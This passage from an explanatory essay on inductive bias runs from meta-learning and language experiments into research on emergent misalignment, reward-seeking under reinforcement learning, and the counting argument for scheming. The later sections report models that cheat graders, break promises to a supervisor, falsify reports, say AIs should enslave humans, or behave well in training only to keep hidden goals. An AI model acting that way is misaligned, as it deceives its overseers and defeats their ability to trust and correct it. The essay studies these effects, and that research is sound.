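|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
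| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

Meta-learning cut the Transformer's deficit against the convolutional network from 62 points to 5, but the LSTM remained so far behind that the gap between the best and worst architectures grew slightly. The Transformer's deficit returned when meta-learning used only ancient alphabets. A convolutional filter works the same way on any alphabet, whereas the Transformer had to learn how parts of an image relate to each other from the alphabets it was trained on.

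The third task was to infer from noisy examples the remainder after dividing a number by some m. When the team meta-trained on odd values of m and tested on even ones, the squared errors were between 0.8 and 2.5. When they meta-trained on values up to 20 and tested on 21 to 40, every error was above 50. Ten training steps from random weights gave a lower error in every comparison. The LSTM with bit-string inputs had an error of 0.018 on values of m seen in meta-training, but 112.8 on the larger ones, against 21.8 from random weights. LSTMs tended to fit curves like those from meta-training, even when the examples clearly didn't match.

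Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights. This seems right for tasks close to those in meta-training, except for the LSTM on handwriting. But their method also learns the step sizes in α, which are part of the algorithm, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

### Distilling a Bayesian prior

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) chose a bias and trained it into a network. They started with a Bayesian model whose prior gives more weight to artificial languages with shorter definitions, such as "one or more copies of AB". They then sampled languages from this prior and had an LSTM meta-learn from them.

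They then tested the prepared LSTM on 56 languages it hadn't seen. It came close to matching an earlier Bayesian learner, while an ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as that learner to do equally well. The prepared LSTM also took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and a week.

The benefit was smaller on English. After training on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, the ordinary network had a perplexity of 19.75 and the pretrained one 19.67. With a much smaller network and one thirty-second of the text, the figures were 57.4 and 51.2. Large networks also gained little from the smallest samples, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a large network needs more English to readjust weights that suit toy languages. The method also worked less well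 on Transformers than on LSTMs, so the architecture still limits which biases a network can acquire.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that this procedure gives a network a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs a whole distribution over hypotheses against the data throughout learning, whereas the prepared LSTM has only a good starting point and then trains on ordinary cross-entropy.

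McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each language after a few passes through the examples (6 to 15 in the cases that Well and colleagues examined). When Well and colleagues continued training to 55 passes, the loss on new strings rose, most clearly for languages whose test strings rarely appeared in the training set.

They also tested the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. After 1,000 training strings with at most 16 a's each, the LSTM correctly predicted where a string should end for up to 38 a's, but ended longer strings too early. With 100,000 training strings, it was correct only up to 45 a's. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule, which works at any length and which an LSTM can represent. McCoy and Griffiths' score didn't reveal this failure because it was based on only the 25 most common strings.

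The disagreement is partly about the word "prior". The good start is an inductive bias by any reasonable definition, since it changes how the network generalises from the same examples. But a Bayesian prior loses influence only as new data arrive, while the LSTM's bias also faded as it trained repeatedly on the same data. Starting weights have a lasting effect only where the loss does not determine the weights, as in the two-weight model. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* describes a method that learns a distribution over weights from a collection of datasets, which is closer to what Well and colleagues mean by a prior.

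### Brackets before English

Training on artificial languages without meta-learning can also help. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on one of four such languages before training them on web text.

| Language | Example | Effect on later loss |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket, nested | (()()) | lower |
| Many kinds of bracket, nested | ([]{}) | second lowest |
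| Many kinds of bracket, may cross | ([)] | lowest |
| Copying | 123123 | no help |

For a model with 160 million parameters, the best preparation was 500 steps of training on crossing brackets, or about 30 million tokens. Much longer preparation did harm. Training on random strings made the later loss worse, so not all early training helps. The two languages with many kinds of bracket also helped more than the same number of extra steps on web text.

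Training a billion-parameter model on crossing brackets before web text reduced the total number of tokens needed to reach the same loss by 33%, counting the bracket tokens. For example, if 500 steps on brackets and 6,000 on web text reach a loss that normally takes 10,000 steps on web text, the saving is 35%, because the total is 6,500 steps.

Brackets contain no English words or facts, so the model must have learned something more like a preference for certain structures. Hu and colleagues found that attention heads the model had used for brackets were still important for its grammar after it learned English.

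They had predicted that a useful language must have nested structure and be one that Transformers can learn well enough to handle longer strings. The results only partly support this. The language with many kinds of nested brackets came second, although by their classification it fails the learnability condition, while the language with a single kind of bracket meets both conditions. A simpler explanation may be that the single-bracket language has only two symbols, while the other three have 128 each.

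The billion-parameter model was trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens of natural language, roughly a ten-thousandth of Kimi K2's training data. The 33% saving would need to be tested at Kimi K2's scale, since abundant text may teach the same structures anyway.

### Probing a pretrained model

Pretraining on ordinary data also leaves a bias, but nobody chooses it in advance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduce an inductive-bias probe to measure it. They create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on an underlying state, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, and fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each. They then look at each copy's answers to new inputs. If the model's bias follows the state, the copies should treat inputs with the same state alike and usually distinguish inputs with different states.

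Researchers trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. When they ran a program that searches for formulas on the model's predictions, it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simple learner the true masses and positions, the same program recovered Newton's law from its predictions.

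The simulation left out the pull between planets, so Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict every orbit. The pretraining loss therefore did little to favor a Newtonian description. Results for the board game Othello are similar. A Transformer pretrained on game records usually predicted legal moves, but it scored 0.62 out of 1 for distinguishing different boards, compared with 0.84 for an untrained Transformer. It tended to treat boards that allow the same next moves as the same board, and predicting legal moves doesn't require telling them apart.

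*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the orbit failure to biases that the Transformer lacks. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as tokens, but an untrained Transformer has no information that bins 340 and 341 are neighbours. Transformers learned the Newtonian model after fairly simple changes gave them a few general biases, such as smoothness in space and a focus on recent positions. Pretraining on twenty billion tokens had not been enough without these biases.

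Researchers can also probe a language model without changing its weights. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen models up to 49 examples of a numerical function in the prompt and had them predict its value at a new point. The researchers calculated how probable each answer would be under Bayesian priors that favour anything from very jagged functions to very smooth ones. The answers fitted the most jagged prior best when the function had one input, and the smoothest prior best when it had three or four.

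The better fit to a jagged prior is doubtful evidence of a preference for jagged functions, because a jagged prior allows a wider range of answers and so makes almost any answer look more probable. Akata and colleagues checked this with a learner that had a smooth prior, and its answers also fitted the jagged prior better. The preference for smooth functions of several inputs is harder to dismiss, since this distortion favors jagged priors. Attention or the pretraining text could be the source of these preferences, and the experiment doesn't show which.

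### Can models learn impossible languages?

The linguist Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models learn real languages and languages no human could learn with equal ease, and so reveal nothing about human language. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training small GPT-2 models from random weights on English altered by various rules. The table applies some of these rules to "She reads long books at night", where S marks a singular verb.

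| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | books She at long night reads |
| One fixed reordering for each sentence length | long night She books reads at |
| Every other word, then the rest | She long at reads books night |
| The verb's ending moves four words later | She read long books at night S |

The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. Perplexity was highest for random orders, followed by fixed reorderings. In the last language, the models learned to place the verb's ending by counting, but less readily than when the ending directly followed the verb.

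Higher perplexity doesn't always indicate a bias. Putting ten different words in random order can add as much as ln(10!), or 15.1 nats, to the loss on a sentence, which no learner could avoid. Fixed reorderings are a fairer test because they are reversible, so an ideal learner that knew the rule would have the same total loss on each sentence as in English. GPT-2's difficulty with them therefore suggests an inductive bias, though not necessarily a linguistic one. Each sentence length has its own rule, so these reorderings would be hard for any learner that favours simple rules. The counting language is more informative because its rule is short.

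In 2026, Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-wrote the GPT-2 study, replied to their critics. Bolhuis and colleagues had called language models useless for linguistics because they model the probabilities of word strings, whereas human language has a hierarchical structure. Futrell and Mahowald answered that a network trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as people who learn a language from sound can represent more than sound. They cited two studies that used the same training sentences. In one, recurrent networks learned to turn statements into questions by a rule based on word order. In the other, language models with a different training objective learned the hierarchical rule.

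GPT-2, at least, does not seem to learn possible and impossible languages equally well. But critics are right that language models can learn some rules that no known human language uses. Their bias against such rules is a preference that enough data can override.

### How pretraining blurs the line between model and data bias

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so any preference in them counts as model bias, even though much of it came from data. For example, reward models built on Llama and Gemma scored answers differently even when researchers controlled the preference data. This difference is model bias during reward training, but it may have come from the pretraining text, the architecture or both. The terms "model bias" and "data bias" are therefore clear only when we specify the stage of training.

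This also limits the earlier argument that neither the architecture nor the optimiser can systematically favour "he" over "she". That argument holds only if the starting weights treat the two tokens alike, which is true on average of random weights but not of pretrained ones. Suppose a model has learned from its pretraining text to expect men in every manual trade. If engineers then fine-tune it on a few balanced sentences about farriers, it may still favour "he" in contexts those sentences don't cover. The fine-tuning data would be unbiased, and the model bias would come from the pretraining text, which the engineers may never have seen.

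## What do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning favour in a pretrained model?

Fine-tuning a model on a few sentences about farriers may leave its assumptions about other trades unchanged, but some small datasets change a model's behaviour far outside their subject.

### Emergent misalignment

A model is misaligned if it pursues ends its developers don't want. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. When misalignment spreads from narrow training data to general conversation, researchers call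 it emergent misalignment.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a coding model from the Qwen family. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, so insecure code alone can't explain it. The difference seems to be that in the original data the assistant quietly harmed someone who had asked for help.

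Fine-tuning on bad advice has a similar effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 prompts about other subjects, with eight answers to each prompt. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the one trained on financial advice and 27.3% for the one trained on sports advice.

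The training data don't determine which rule the model should learn. Thousands of examples of bad medical advice fit the rules "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice" equally well. Which rule the model learns depends on inductive bias, and some of that bias must come from pretraining, because a network with random weights has no concept of advice.

### Why the broad rule wins

Soligo, Turner and colleagues examined this choice in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They trained a model to give bad medical advice but behave normally otherwise, by penalising the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on other subjects. The model can therefore represent the narrow rule, so a restriction bias doesn't explain why it fails to learn that rule without the penalty.

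They then compared the narrow solution with the general one. As *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* also notes, the general solution consistently had the lower loss, even though the data were narrow. It was also more stable under random disturbances. And it had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made the difference between good and bad behaviour important.

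The two-weight model, in which gradient descent stops at the solution nearest to its starting point, roughly illustrates why this matters. If pretraining has left a model with one internal direction that runs from helpful to harmful, a short move along it fits the medical data. Learning the narrow rule requires the same move plus a second change that cancels it on every other subject.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained one model on one dataset with 29 different learning-rate schedules to see whether any would avoid emergent misalignment. No run combined an equally low training loss with better behaviour elsewhere. They could also use a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Both results suggest that the pretrained model strongly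 influences where the misalignment appears.

Other researchers put more weight on the data. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment spreads more readily when training and test prompts have a similar structure, and when a prompt leaves room for a coherent harmful answer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in answer length can distort such experiments. These differences accounted for most of the apparent, almost immediate recovery of misaligned models after a few good examples. With lengths equalised, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

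The exact percentages above are not very reliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate shifted substantially when different judges scored the same answers, and in which the usual score didn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The controls provide much stronger evidence that the effect exists. But about 70% of the advice models' answers were not misaligned, so even the "general" solution is far from a rule that the model always follows.

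One remedy exploits the bias. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, first trained a small add-on to produce the unwanted trait. They attached it, froze it, fine-tuned the model on mixed data, and then removed the add-on. Because the add-on already produced the bad behaviour, training put less pressure on the rest of the model to learn it. Across nine set-ups, this suppressed unwanted traits while keeping more of the wanted ones than a KL penalty did, since a KL penalty also restrains generalisation that engineers want. The size of the improvement is uncertain.

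### How reinforcement learning selects

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own, a grader scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. The grader may be a reward model or a program that checks the answers, for example by running tests on code. With either grader, reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally.

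Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates the consequences with a model that has three options. Each option i has a score θᵢ, and its probability pᵢ is proportional to e^θᵢ. On average, a training step of size η changes the score by

Δθᵢ = η pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the option's reward and r̄ is the average reward. The factor pᵢ appears because the model tries likely options more often.

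Suppose strategies A and B both earn a reward of 1, and the third option fails and earns 0. A starts with a probability of 20% and B with 10%, so the average reward is 0.3. A's score then rises in proportion to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and B's to only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. With very small steps, training proceeds like this:

| Success rate | Strategy A | Strategy B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 2 |
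| 52% | 37% | 15% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| 98% | 90% | 8% | 11 |

A becomes dominant even though the grader never prefers it to B. Geodesic proves that the ratio of A to B keeps rising as long as training continues. Suppose A means solving the task to help the user, and B means solving it to please the grader. The success rate would be the same whichever motive became dominant, and the difference would show only in situations where the two motives lead to different actions.

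Chance also affects the outcome, because real training estimates the averages from a limited number of answers. When A and B started equally likely, simulated runs ended with very different mixtures of the two, depending on which came up more in the first few steps. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation, so here the details of the algorithm determine how much the outcome depends on chance.

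The growing ratio depends on how the model turns scores into probabilities. If each step instead changed every probability in proportion to pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), the ratio would stay at 2 forever. For language models, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a rule that, with its noise and correction terms left out, is roughly

Δπᵢ = η πᵢ Σⱼ πⱼ Kᵢⱼ Aⱼ

Here πᵢ is the probability of answer i, Aⱼ measures how much better than average answer j is, and Kᵢⱼ measures how much training on answer j carries over to answer i. Training on likely answers therefore also raises the probability of similar answers, and a strategy that already covers many likely answers gains probability from all of them.

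A head start can permanently decide between strategies that earn the same reward, but it only delays a strategy that earns more. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average, because the model can't solve every case, and cheating always earns 1. If the model starts with 10% honest attempts and 5% cheating, the average reward is 0.13. The honest score rises in proportion to 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.067 and the cheating score to 0.05 × 0.87 = 0.044, so honesty becomes more common relative to cheating. But once the model makes 95% honest attempts and cheats in the other 5%, the average reward is 0.81. Honest attempts now earn less than average, so further training favours cheating.

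### Smaller changes than supervised fine-tuning

We would expect reinforcement learning to disturb a model less than fine-tuning does, because the model learns from its own answers. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* by training copies of the same base model with each method on the same dataset. The table gives percentage scores on mathematics problems (MATH500), common-sense questions and science questions (SciQ).

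| Base model | Further training | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | supervised | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | reinforcement | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | supervised | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Both methods taught mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning cost the larger model most of its common-sense score. (The smaller model's jump from 20% to 50% is harder to interpret. The questions have five options, so it started at the level of guessing and may mainly have learned how to answer in the right form.)

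The team also split the models' internal activity into separate features. Most features were present both before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised ones, while reinforcement learning made fewer and more gradual changes. When the researchers switched off a small set of features that reinforcement learning had strengthened, the model did worse on a range of tasks.

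The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. In supervised fine-tuning of this kind, the model copies full solutions from a teacher model, whose style may be unfamiliar to it, and this could cause some of the forgetting. In either case, a model that changes less keeps more of the biases it got from pretraining, including bad ones.

### Does reinforcement learning make models seek reward?

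A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it expects the grader to reward, while a well-aligned one bases it on what users and developers want. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, the two behave identically, so the training data can't distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell after training whether a model follows the grader's preferences or users'. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers, for example, single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style that the grader prefers in that copy's documents, the model is following the grader. The documents had to cover both parties, because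 models trained on documents about only one party's preference tended to infer that the others shared it. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test.

The team checked the method on three models it had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

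They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's preferences relative to those of any other party grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little, so a better ability to absorb documents doesn't by itself explain the growth. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

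A further test, with higher stakes than the one involving quotation marks, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. The model could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
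| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Using log-odds keeps gaps between rates comparable when the rates are close to 0% or 100%. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

These results are weak evidence of how often the released o3 breaks promises, since the checkpoints had no safety training and the documents deliberately set honesty against success. They are better evidence of the direction of change, because more reinforcement learning made the same family of models more sensitive to the grader. Measured sensitivity also rose, as expected, in models that others had trained to cheat on tests. In one of them, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

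The trend may not hold for every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with public OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The content and length of the training run could explain the difference, as could the replication's smaller scale.

### Variety as a cause

One hypothesis about the content of training is that variety encourages reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a post with a toy model of the process, assumes that a model reasons about reward with probability p. It succeeds at a rate S when it does and at a rate L, from skills specific to the task, when it doesn't:

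R = pS + (1 − p)L

Suppose p is 0.1%, S is 0.7 and L is 0.5. If an adjustable log-odds score sets each of p and L, the slope of R is p(1 − p)(S − L), or about 0.0002, for reward-seeking and (1 − p)L(1 − L), or about 0.25, for the local skill. With a single kind of task, the local skill can improve until reward-seeking has no advantage left. But if there are 1,000 kinds of task, and reward-seeking carries over fully between them while local skills don't carry over at all, the slopes for reward-seeking add up to about 0.2, close to the 0.25 for each local skill.

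The post calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins the critical diversity. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the higher this number, and *Physics of RL* finds that the relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The post acknowledges that the result depends on strong assumptions, namely that every answer is either reward-seeking or not, and that the effects of different tasks add linearly. A commenter pointed out that reward-seeking may itself depend on local skills, since a reward-seeking model still has to know how to program to satisfy a programming grader.

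*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes replacing such assumptions with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, splits the change in how common a trait is into the contributions of separate training pressures.

If variety in training environments does encourage reward-seeking, the usual fix for spurious features won't work against it. If a network relies on a bright pixel, engineers can add images in which the pixel is missing or wrong. But every training environment has a grader, so adding environments doesn't separate satisfying the grader from succeeding. To separate them, engineers would need cases where the grader rewards something other than what they want, and training on those cases would teach the wrong behaviour.

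### Good behaviour spreads too

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour generalises as broadly as bad behaviour. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model got the same amount of training on ordinary data only.

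The model with the added data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating in code.

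Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its behaviour on other subjects declined much less than a baseline model's did. But the baseline had had no reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that newer models had less room to improve and needed better data.

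This finding and the one about o3 could both be true of the same model. A reward-seeker trained with graders that reward honesty would also do well on tests of honesty if it treated the tests as graded. Højmark and colleagues make this point about alignment evaluations in general. Applying their method to OpenAI's beneficial-trait model would help show whether the model's improvements depend on what it expects graders to reward.

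### The counting argument for scheming

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal, for instance by keeping that goal intact until the model has more freedom to act. Nobody could identify a schemer from its training performance. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) and *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) both discuss an argument that training might produce schemers simply because so many different schemers are possible.

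According to this argument, few goals are close enough to what training rewards to make a model behave well for its own sake. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it achieve most of them. Far more of the goals that lead to good performance therefore belong to schemers. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which scheming deserves substantial weight because there are many ways to be a schemer, unless something about training works against it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for models trained by ordinary methods and capable of it.

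In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. The great majority of functions that fit a training set do no better than chance on new inputs. Networks generalise anyway because training doesn't pick functions uniformly at random, and there is no reason to think it picks goals that way either. They also doubted that a model has a separate goal that could be swapped for another without changing the model's behaviour.

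The probability that a model is a schemer depends on both the number of scheming and honest goals and how likely each goal is. Suppose there are 1,000 scheming goals and 10 honest ones. If all are equally likely, the probability is 99%. If each honest goal is 1,000 times as likely as each scheming one, it falls to 9%.

Hubinger replied that a sound version of the argument should weight functions by something like simplicity instead of counting them equally. This rules out most functions that fail on new inputs, because memorising arbitrary answers takes a long description. It may not rule out schemers, because a schemer could have a very simple goal and work out from its general knowledge what training rewards, while an honest model's goal has to specify what its developers want, which might take a longer description.

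With this reply, the argument survives the comparison with overfitting, but it becomes a claim about what is simple for a particular network. After pretraining on human text, a model already has detailed representations of what people want, so referring to them may add little complexity. The experiments on emergent misalignment and beneficial traits also suggest this, since small amounts of data changed a model's conduct broadly, for better or worse. Training could also select against scheming because, as Carlsmith notes, a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to behave well.

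The argument's premises need different kinds of support. The claim that most long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training is about planning, and doesn't depend on inductive bias. The claim that such goals outnumber honest ones depends on how one counts goals. The claim that more numerous goals are therefore more likely to be learned is about inductive bias alone.

Experiments on that step mostly support Belrose and Pope. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small convolutional networks to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. The goals "reach red things" and "reach crosses" fit this training equally well. Brown and Young then put the trained networks in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each network reached first.

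The agents favoured some goals over others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered more than other shapes. When a second stage of training had a different target, the agents kept some of their preference for features of the first. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents preferred that feature more strongly and learned less about the second target's new feature. The preferences were also consistent enough that a single score for each object, fitted to part of the results from 108 agents, correctly predicted the more popular object in 90% of the remaining pairs.

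These results come from tiny networks with very simple goals. They show that architecture and training history make some goals much more likely than others, so counting the possible goals is a poor way to predict which one an agent will have. They don't show that training avoids schemers. In the toy models of reinforcement learning, a rare way of thinking can still become dominant if it earns more reward or transfers better than the alternatives. If scheming and honesty earn the same reward, whichever is more common before reinforcement learning has the advantage, and pretraining largely determines which is more common.

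The o3 results bear on the argument only indirectly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that fit training as well as any motive can. A model might want the reward itself or want it as a means to something else, as a schemer would. Højmark and colleagues designed their measure to detect sensitivity to the grader, whatever its cause, so we can't tell from a rising score which of these motives a model has. The rise does suggest that, at least in that run, reinforcement learning moved the model away from the motive its developers intended.
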